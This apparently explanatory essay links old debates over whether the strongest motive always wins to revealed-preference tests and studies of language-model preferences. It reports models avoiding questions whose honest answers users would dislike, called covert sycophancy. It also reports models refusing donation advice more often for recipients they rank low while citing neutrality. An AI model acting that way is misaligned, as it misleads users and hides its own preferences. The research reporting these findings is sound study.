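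The theologian Archibald Alexander, in *The Division of Motives, Into Rational and Animal*, agreed that the two kinds of motive differ, and he took Reid to mean that their influence can never be compared. Trade-offs let us compare them. Suppose an official refuses £1,000 to leak a document but accepts £5,000, and further offers put his switching point near £3,000. His scruple about leaking is then about as strong as his desire for £3,000, although honesty and money are different things. If he would also give up his club membership for £1,000, we can predict that he will give it up when the only alternative is leaking the document.

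The definition of "strongest" does not guarantee this forecast. If the official leaks the document to stay in the club, no fixed scale of strengths with these values describes him. Edwards could still say that the strengths had changed since we measured them, because he allowed that the same object may attract a man one day and not the next. So the forecast tests Edwards's thesis only if we also assume that the official's preferences are stable.

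Edwards sometimes made a weaker claim. In a passage that Thomason quotes, Edwards leaves aside whether the strongest motive always determines the will, and says that at least in some cases a "previous bias or inclination" is so powerful that the act is sure to follow. This is easier to test, because a man's record may reveal a strong habit before he faces the next temptation. But it covers only extreme cases, and many people who believe in free will would accept it.

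### Choices without a strongest motive

The English philosopher Samuel Clarke anticipated Reid's comparison with the judge. In letters to Leibniz in 1715 and 1716, he objected to comparing a mind with a balance. A balance is passive, so equal weights leave it at rest, but Clarke thought a person has the power to move himself and may use it when the motives are strong, when they are weak, or when the options are exactly alike. Reid likewise held that motives do not act. He compared them to advice, which would be pointless if the person receiving it had no power to take or refuse it.

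Clarke and Reid thought that choices between identical options supported this view. The standard example is Leibniz's donkey between two equal bales of hay, known as Buridan's ass. In Reid's version, a man has to pay a shilling and owns two hundred equally good ones. He can obviously pay, but he would be stuck if he needed a motive to choose one coin over another.

Leibniz would say that a perception too faint to notice makes the difference. Reid called this an arbitrary supposition without evidence, and added that being moved by a motive we are not conscious of would be like being convinced by an argument we never thought of. According to *Human Motivation in Thomas Reid*, he held that motives have to be conscious.

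We can settle the matter by looking at many choices of a shilling rather than one. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice. This is good evidence that people respond to influences they don't notice. But it doesn't help Edwards much, because being on the right was hardly a motive for wanting the stockings.

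Reid also argued from the shillings that if we can act without any motive, this power could join with a weaker motive and overcome a stronger one. But a power that breaks ties may have no effect when there is no tie. For example, a language model's rule for choosing between tokens with equal scores never makes a lower-scoring token beat a higher-scoring one. Identical options show, at most, that motives leave some choices unsettled. Neither shilling has the stronger motive behind it, so the example does not show whether a stronger motive can lose.

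Daniel Whedon, an American Methodist theologian, claimed in *The Freedom of the Will* (1864) that people do act against their strongest motive. According to *Whedon on the Will*, a review by Newhall published the same year, Whedon argued that a physical cause is "unipotent", meaning that it can have only one effect in given circumstances, whereas the will is an "alternative" cause, which can produce any one of several effects. A person who chose one option therefore had full power, at that very moment, to choose another. Whedon held that asking what made the will produce one choice and not the other is as misplaced as asking what causes a physical cause to produce its effect.

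Whedon found a gap in Edwards's case. The principle that every event has a cause excludes free choices only if every cause is unipotent, meaning that it can produce only one effect, and radioactive decay is a reason to doubt that. But even if a person could have chosen otherwise, it doesn't follow that anyone has ever chosen against the strongest motive. To show that, Whedon needed a way to measure the strength of motives without looking at the choice, which is what Reid had demanded from the necessitarians. Without such a measure, if a woman longs to stay in bed but gets up anyway, Whedon can say that she acted against her strongest motive, and a follower of Edwards can reply that her reasons for getting up were stronger.

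Whedon thought consciousness assures us that we could have chosen otherwise. Even if that feeling is accurate, it does not measure the strength of the motives. His theory also predicts the woman's choice no better than Edwards's does, because an alternative cause accounts equally well for her getting up and her staying in bed. In *Whedon and Hazard on the Will*, Atwater defended Edwards by remarking that after volumes of refutations, Edwards's critics still felt called on to write more. They may have kept writing partly because, without a measure of motive strength, no observed choice could count against either side.

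### The same problem in economics

Economists once explained purchases by utility, which many of them thought of as satisfaction. In 1962 the economist Joan Robinson objected, as Reid had about motives, that this explanation was circular, because utility is whatever makes people want to buy things, and the evidence that things have utility is that people want to buy them.

Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice to try to keep only the part of the theory that purchases could contradict. His main tool was a condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second on another occasion when she could have afforded the first. Violating this condition takes two purchases, and the violation contradicts the theory only if the shopper's preferences were the same both times.

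The weak axiom does not catch every inconsistency, because someone might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without reversing any one comparison. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a test that covers such chains and needs only a finite list of purchases. Earlier theorists, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, had tried to explain a shopper's whole demand function. That function gives what she would buy at every possible combination of prices and income, which nobody ever observes.

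The condition in Afriat's theorem now goes by the name that Hal Varian gave it in 1982, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write $p_i$ for the prices on occasion $i$, $x_i$ for the bundle that the shopper buys then, and $p_i\cdot x_j$ for the cost of bundle $x_j$ at those prices. She reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ if she buys $x_i$ when $x_j$ costs no more:

$$p_i\cdot x_i \ge p_i\cdot x_j$$

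She also reveals one if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$. Here "preference" allows for ties. Her purchases violate GARP if she reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ and yet, on the occasion when she bought $x_j$, the bundle $x_i$ was strictly cheaper:

$$p_j\cdot x_j > p_j\cdot x_i$$

According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. "Increasing" means that more of any good, with no less of the others, gives higher utility.

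Suppose there are only two goods, apples and pears, and the bundle (1, 2) contains one apple and two pears. The table gives two possible histories.

| History | Prices (apple, pear) | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Second | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Second | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 |

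In the first history, the shopper buys more of whichever fruit is dearer. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, she spends 5 on (1, 2). She could have had (2, 1) for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on a third apple, so she must like (1, 2) at least as much as (3, 1). But (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), since it contains an extra apple. When the prices change places, the same reasoning puts (2, 1) at least level with (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2). If *U* is her utility function, then

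$$U(1,2)\ge U(3,1)>U(2,1)\ge U(1,3)>U(1,2)$$

This would make the utility of (1, 2) greater than itself, so no increasing utility function fits.

In the second history, she buys the same two bundles but at each other's prices. She spends 4 each time, and the other bundle costs 5, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. Many utility functions fit these purchases, such as the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. Each purchase scores 2 on that function, which is the highest score she could get with 4 to spend.

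Someone's behaviour can therefore contradict the theory of the consumer, but only because the theory requires utility to increase. Chambers and colleagues note that without a restriction of this kind, complete indifference can explain any behaviour. If the shopper in the first history does not care what she eats, her purchases are consistent. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) quotes a 1959 warning from Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that if researchers treat every inconsistency as indifference, they will probably find indifference everywhere.

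Passing the test may also mean little, because consistency is good evidence of a fixed preference only when erratic choices would probably have failed. Suppose the shopper has 5 to spend each time, can buy fractions of a fruit, and picks a point on her budget line at random, with every point equally likely. She violates GARP only if each purchase falls in the third of its budget line that would cost less than 5 at the other purchase's prices. That happens one time in nine. If the prices never changed, she could not violate GARP however erratically she shopped.

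Real people often fail such tests. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 people in Britain and Germany fifteen menus of money lotteries, and presented each menu five times without feedback. Participants could avoid choosing at a small expected cost. A single ranking of the lotteries could explain all 75 decisions for about a quarter of them. In the last round alone, 57.5 per cent chose consistently with a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. So the hypothesis that people bring a fixed ranking to the laboratory and follow it without error is false for most of these participants. Economists can refute this hypothesis because it requires the ranking to stay the same. Edwards's thesis survives because it doesn't require motives to be stable, so he can say that the participants' motives changed between rounds.

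### Separating the goal from the decision procedure

Suppose an agent passes every consistency test and we know what it would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that we still could not work out its preferences. They call the full list of what the agent does its policy, π. They explain the policy with two components: a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the agent's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

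For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. A mistaken goal can therefore fit an agent's behavior as well as the right one if we are free to assume anything about how the agent pursues it.

A model that always picks the shorter of two lists to sort might prefer short lists and pick what it prefers, prefer long lists and pick what it likes least, or have no preference and just follow the rule "take the shorter list". Its choices also fit a reward of 1 for whatever the model actually does and 0 for everything else, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This is the empty reading of "the strongest motive wins" in mathematical form, because the reward is derived from the choice it is supposed to explain.

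Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any program that contains such a pair for this agent can also produce its policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines will turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that rewards everything the agent does. No pair can therefore be much simpler than these trivial ones. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so "prefers long lists and picks the worst" is about as simple as "prefers short lists and picks the best".

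They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being would be more complicated than the trivial ones, because it has to state exactly how biased the person is. A full account would have to include details like those from one experiment they cite, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative considerations, and all the comparisons assume a programming language that can express operations like negation briefly. But the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to determine what the agent wants.

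The difference between the pairs matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent, since he may give it long lists when it wants short ones, but it makes no difference to a forecaster. Armstrong and Mindermann begin by assuming that the observer can already predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, so an agent can be fully predictable while its motives remain unknown.

In practice we attribute goals to each other with some success. When a chess player loses a game she could have won, we say she wanted to win and blundered, not that she skilfully pursued defeat. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Chambers and colleagues rely on similar assumptions when they prove that enough choices will reveal a person's preference,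 even if she makes mistakes, provided she picks the better of two options more often than not and small changes to the options can break any tie. The first condition rules out someone who usually picks the option she likes less, and the second rules out someone who is indifferent to everything. Both conditions are sensible, but choice data alone could not establish them, because either of these people could behave exactly like an ordinary chooser.

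### Forecasts that can fail

The thesis could be false if we set the strengths of the motives beforehand and test them on choices we didn't use to set them. Suppose we have seen the model choose 20 words over 40 and 10 over 30. If we define reward as 1 for whatever the model does, we can't predict how it will choose between 25 and 35. If we instead assume that it prefers fewer words, we predict that it will choose 25, and we could be wrong. Researchers now test the preferences of language models this way, by fitting utilities to some choices and checking them against others they held back.

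A run of correct forecasts counts against the idea that we are merely redescribing each choice afterwards. It does not count against the reversed pair, which also predicts 25, or against the possibility that the model is simply following a rule. It also does not count against Reid's view, since both he and his opponents would expect a forecaster to be right nine times in ten. Reid granted that we predict actions from motives "with great probability", though never with certainty. He thought that free people would be just as predictable, because the foolish would generally use their liberty to take the nearest pleasure and the wise would use theirs to pursue a greater but more distant good.

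They disagree about the tenth case. Edwards and Priestley would say that the forecaster had measured the motives badly or had missed a change in them. To refute them, we would need to measure the strength of each motive exactly, immediately before the choice, and then see the weaker one win. Nobody can measure a person's motives this exactly. With a language model, an engineer can read the logits before the program draws its random number. If the logits are the strengths of the model's motives, then the stronger motive sometimes loses, as it did whenever the model in the sorting example wrote B. A defender of the thesis may deny that logits are motives, but then he needs another measure that he can take before the draw. If he says only that the motive for B must have been stronger whenever the model wrote B, he is again measuring strength by which motive prevails.

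## How do modern methods predict a model's choices from its preferences?

To predict a language model's choices, researchers usually infer its preferences from some of its choices and use them to predict others. The predictions are probabilities, so refuting them takes a long run of answers rather than one surprising answer.

### From pairwise choices to a forecast

The researcher starts with a list of options, which may be tasks, questions or descriptions of events, and asks the model to choose between two at a time. Many models favour the option in a particular position, so the researcher either randomises the order or presents each pair both ways round. The researcher then fits the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, uses them to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit, and counts how many predictions are correct.

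Turning utilities into probabilities requires an assumption about how choices vary. Wang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option *i* has utility $u_i$ and option *j* has utility $u_j$, then

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two tokens at temperature 1, with utilities in place of logits. Wang and colleagues also fitted a constant for position, to separate a habit of picking the first option from a preference for certain tasks.

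Suppose a model chooses sorting over translating 75 times in 100, and translating over writing metaphors 75 times in 100. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so each gap in Bradley-Terry utility is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Sorting should therefore lead metaphors by 2.2, which means odds of 9 to 1. The model should choose sorting over metaphors 90 per cent of the time, although nobody has offered it that pair. If it chooses sorting only half the time over many trials, no fixed set of Bradley-Terry utilities fits all three rates.

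Elo scores are the same utilities in smaller units, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds. A gap of 600 points means odds of about 32 to 1:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-600/400}}=\frac{1}{1.032}\approx 0.97$$

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different assumption in 1927. In his model, an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). If option *x* has average utility $m_x$ and variance $s_x^2$, then

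$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this model, which allows some options to have a steadier appeal than others. If *x* leads by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, *x* wins 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, it wins only 69 per cent. For the sorting example, Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 91 per cent instead of 90, so the choice of model makes little difference there.

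The forecasts depend only on the differences between utilities, so comparisons must link the options. Wang and colleagues arranged 200 questions in ten categories of twenty. They compared each question only with those in the same position in other categories, such as the third with the third, which left twenty groups with no comparisons between them. Their program penalised extreme scores, which in effect gave every group the same average. A forecast for two questions from different groups would rest on this assumption of equal averages rather than on the models' choices.

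### Logits as utilities

Economists often describe erratic choosers with a random utility model. As Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, define it, a person takes the option with the highest sum of utility and a random term. Buchanan and Foster showed that a language model choosing one token by softmax fits this description exactly. The logit $u_i$ is the utility of token *i*, and the temperature *T* sets the size of the random term:

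$$U_i=u_i+T\varepsilon_i$$

The random terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below *x* is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

Token *i* wins if the random term of every rival *j* is below $(u_i-u_j)/T+\varepsilon_i$. For a given value of $\varepsilon_i$, we multiply the chances for all the rivals. We then average over the possible values of $\varepsilon_i$, and writing *t* for $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ leaves a simple integral:

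$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt=\frac{1}{K},\qquad K=\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}$$

The sum includes token *i* itself, which contributes 1. With logits of 2 for A and 1 for B at temperature 1, *K* is 1 + 0.368, so the softmax probability of A is 1/1.368, or 0.731.

The proof shows only that the two procedures give the same probabilities. The usual decoder draws one random number, not one for each token, so there may be no separate random terms to add to the logits. A random utility chooser resembles Edwards's account of choice in that it always takes the option with the highest total. But that total includes a random term that has nothing to do with the options, and Edwards counted as a motive only what the mind has in view.

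Softmax can also be used to measure how closely an agent follows its utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, multiplies an agent's expected utilities by a number called its sensitivity before applying softmax. At zero sensitivity the agent chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite sensitivity it always takes the best option, as Edwards said people do. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about coloured balls in urns, and found that temperature systematically affected sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task.

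Helzner also found that choices under uncertainty reveal sensitivity much better than they reveal beliefs and utilities. An agent that refuses a bet may think it is unlikely to win or may care little about the prize, and both explanations can give the same forecast.

### Six tests of a stable utility

Buchanan and Foster's proof would hold even for a very inconsistent model, because softmax turns any set of logits into probabilities and every new prompt produces new logits. They therefore tested whether the logits behave like stable utilities in twelve models. Seven were open-weight models, whose logits anyone can read. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for which they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers.

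Each prompt offered a choice of investment portfolios and gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of each. It ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the model's next token would be its choice. For most of the tests, the researchers also swapped the labels and used the two results to remove the effect of position. The scores below are averages for each model, where 1 is perfect.

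| Test | What a stable utility requires | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
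| Continuity | A portfolio that improves gradually from worse than another to better passes a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well when one portfolio was plainly better, and they rarely contradicted themselves across pairs. But nine of the twelve did badly when the portfolios were identical, scoring below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means they chose one of the two more than 95% of the time. This bias doesn't hurt an investor when the portfolios are identical, but anyone predicting a model's choice between nearly equal options needs to know the order in which they were presented.

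Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It picked whichever one was listed as option A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They concluded that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they showed that counting such cases as 50–50 helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better across many models.

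I would not need a strategy of expressing indifference to explain this, since a fixed bonus for option A would have the same effect.

The bonus would decide the choice only when the options were otherwise close. Under either explanation, averaging over both orders gives a better estimate of what the model prefers.

Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than the other two often changed the odds between them. Gemma 4, a Google model, had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. Utilities fitted to pairs may therefore predict which of three options a model prefers without predicting how often it will choose that option. Edwards could accept this because he thought a motive's strength, unlike a fixed utility, depends on how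 the mind views its object at the time.

Buchanan and Foster also report that models with a strong position bias tend to be affected by irrelevant options, but their scores give this little support. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on independence, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24.

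### Measuring and installing an attitude to risk

A separate utility for every portfolio would be cumbersome, so Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula that covers them all:

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. A second number, κ, converts a gap in *V* into a gap in logits. All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse, with values ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

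For example, a model might choose between a risky portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. For Qwen, the risky portfolio has a value of 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000, or 6.9, and the safer one has a value of 4.6. Multiplying the difference by Qwen's κ of 0.311 gives a logit gap of 0.71, so the formula predicts that Qwen will choose the risky portfolio 67 per cent of the time, ignoring the effect of position. For Ministral, the values are −1.4 and 3.6. With its κ of 0.098, the formula predicts that it will choose the safer portfolio 62 per cent of the time.

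Buchanan and Foster then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they had chosen. For each training pair, they calculated the logit gap that a target β would produce and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between that gap and the model's own. They tested the model on portfolios not used in training. With a target of 0.0001, its measured β was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but its standard errors imply that both fall well outside. The differences from the targets are still very small in practical terms.

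Training also nearly eliminated the model's position bias. Its score for independence of irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with the lower target but fell to 0.800 with the higher one. Training can therefore produce the right attitude to risk while making the strength of a preference depend more on which other options are offered.

The experiment tests the measurement method well because the researchers knew what β should be. It does not show that the model acquired a goal, because a rule that imitates the target utility would produce the same choices. The models also answered in a single token, without reasoning first, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether they would show the same preferences after reasoning.

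### Coherence in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested a much wider range of preferences on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two events it would prefer. These are stated preferences, because the model's choice did not cause either event to happen.

The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of compute. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs, fitted utilities, and then focused on pairs of events that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They generally asked each question ten times at temperature 1, with the events in both orders.

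They then tested the fitted utilities on held-out pairs. A prediction counted as correct if the model more often chose the event with the higher utility. Accuracy rose steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. But this scoring method treats a 60–40 preference the same as a 99–1 preference. If a model chooses the kayak six times in ten, the prediction "kayak" counts as correct, even though it is wrong for four in ten individual answers.

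More capable models also had fewer contradictory preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If each choice were an independent coin toss, a quarter of triples would form a cycle. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, put them after long passages about software, or changed the labels.

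Some of the predictions went beyond the original pairs. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered in their own words. However, fitted utilities do not predict all behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement in models' work when they used the models' preferences as incentives.

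Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model one event at a time and trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to estimate the event's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probe's predictions came close to those of the fitted utilities. This matters for the old dispute about motive strength because a probe can estimate an option's strength before the model has anything to compare it with, although the researchers needed the model's earlier choices to train the probe.

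Wang and colleagues found the same link with capability in revealed preferences. Among their twenty models, cycles were rarer in those that scored higher on a general capability index, with a correlation of −0.67 for questions. They counted cycles in the models' actual answers, without removing position bias. When they excluded the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and was only −0.25 for workplace tasks, a result that could easily be due to chance.

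Chance can also produce cycles when preferences are stable. In the earlier example, the model chooses sorting over translating 75 per cent of the time, translating over metaphors 75 per cent, and sorting over metaphors 90 per cent. If we take one answer for each pair, the three answers will form a cycle about 11 times in 100. These cycles are rarer when preferences are stronger, and Wang and colleagues found that preferences also grow stronger with capability. Some of the fall in cycles may therefore come from stronger preferences rather than more consistent ones.

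### What models choose to do

In an experiment on tedium, Wang and colleagues had models choose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, such as sorting 20 words or sorting 40. The tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, so they were not simply trying to write less. This difference was larger in more capable models, a trend that was clear among models that always reason before answering and less certain among those that do not.

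In another experiment, twenty models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers also invited the models to write about anything, then had a language model invent questions that could have prompted the resulting texts. Nearly all the models preferred these "leisure" questions. Requests to explain concepts or troubleshoot problems came next, while requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all twenty.

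Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Having such an answer lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, or odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing it over an otherwise similar question, after the analysis accounted for other features such as the risk of harm. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model spares the user's feelings by answering something else. However, the models themselves labelled the questions, and they agreed only moderately on the labels.

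The last experiment used workplace tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work, and real estate was the least preferred. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models could not know this when they chose.

One model's preferences are a fair guide to another's. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors of work. A forecaster could therefore make a reasonable first guess about a new model before collecting any of its choices.

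Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. They mostly mean the rewards that companies use after a model has learned to predict text. Companies reward models for doing tedious work, and have no obvious reason to make them dislike real estate. But predicting human writing is also a training objective, and people complain about dull work more often than about inventing metaphors, so a model could pick up the same pattern without any reward for it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that capable models have similar utilities because their training text overlaps.

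### Motives and fitted utilities

To refute a probabilistic forecast, we need to know how much variation to expect. GARP does not allow for noise, so a single mistaken choice can violate it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use the common ratio effect to show how noise can make a test misleading. In this effect, people prefer a sure payment to a larger risky one but switch to the riskier option when the chances of winning both shrink by the same proportion, which violates expected utility theory.

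Suppose that in a softmax model, a sure payment's utility is 1 higher than a gamble's, so a woman chooses the payment 73 per cent of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four reduces the difference to 0.25, and she now chooses the safer option only 56 per cent of the time. Her preferences have not changed, but a test that requires equal percentages would count this as a violation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing only whether the option chosen more often changes. By that standard, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show a violation, compared with 78 per cent in a previous survey.

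The same caution applies to language models. A fitted utility can fail to predict a model's choices because the preference was unstable or because the researcher made the wrong assumption about noise. Checking whether the model's favourite option changes helps to distinguish the two. Edwards's thesis cannot fail in either way, because he held that the strongest motive always wins and that its strength may vary between occasions.

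| | Necessitarian motive | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | The total pull of an option on the mind, for which Edwards gave no method of measurement | How strongly the model tends to choose an option over others |
| When? | At the moment of choice | Before the predicted choice, from other choices |
| Must it stay the same between choices? | No | Yes, or the forecast will fail |
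| Is the prediction certain or probable? | Certain, for anyone who knew every motive's strength | Probable |
| What would refute it? | A weaker motive winning, after someone had measured the strengths independently | Held-out choices that differ from the predicted frequencies by more than chance allows |

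## Do preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another?

Most of the forecasts in the last section used a model's choices between many pairs of events to predict its choice between two more. Predicting how a model will behave at work requires a harder test, in which researchers measure a preference with one kind of choice and look for its effects in another.

### Offering models what they prefer

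Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people often do. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes of four types: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. They fitted utilities to each model's choices with Thurstone's formula. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

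Next, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges picked the model's text as the best. Each comparison used two texts by the same model for the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcomes they were written for.

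The text with the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This result alone would prove little, because the models may already have been writing as well as they could, or the judges may have been unable to tell good work from bad. To check, Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plea for effort to one of the two prompts. The texts written with the plea won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. These texts were also longer and contained rarer words.

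The content of a prize can affect the models' work, so they were not attending only to the task. When the prize would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no prize, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes did not reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

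The null result does not rule out small effects. The win rate excludes ties, which made up 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the rate from 51.2 per cent to roughly 50.6, so any benefit from a preferred prize was small on average. But judges who often cannot tell two texts apart would also miss a slight improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful prizes from causes that companies had probably trained models to oppose, not from the fitted rankings. If the models would also have ranked these causes very low, then a preference did affect their work, though only by making it worse. In three of the four types of outcome, even the low-ranked prizes were good, such as saving one jellyfish or one person, which may partly explain why utility gaps had no reliable effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because the low-ranked policies included a nationwide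 ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, and utility gaps had no reliable effect there either.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences had very small effects on performance in some models. They measured how five models from two unnamed companies ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. The models then answered yes/no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

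The researchers also tested the models on longer tasks that required web searches, programming tools or breaking into practice computer systems. They found no significant effect of preference, but they used only the five most preferred and five least preferred recipients for each model and say they could have missed small effects.

### Questions close to the original

Preferences predicted the models' advice much better. When Slama and colleagues asked the five models which of two recipients a user should donate to, the recommendations matched each model's own preference ranking almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The correlations were 0.80 to 0.91 when the models advised a user on how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients.

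Models often refused to give such advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that it depended on which charity she had asked about. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite recipients, they almost always said that the decision was personal. For their least favourite, they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals, and more often said that they had to stay neutral.

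The advice is good evidence that the rankings matter to users, but weaker evidence that preferences carry over to new settings, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt for advice on pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. The preference may not have caused the advice either, since both answers could come from what the model had learned about each recipient during training.

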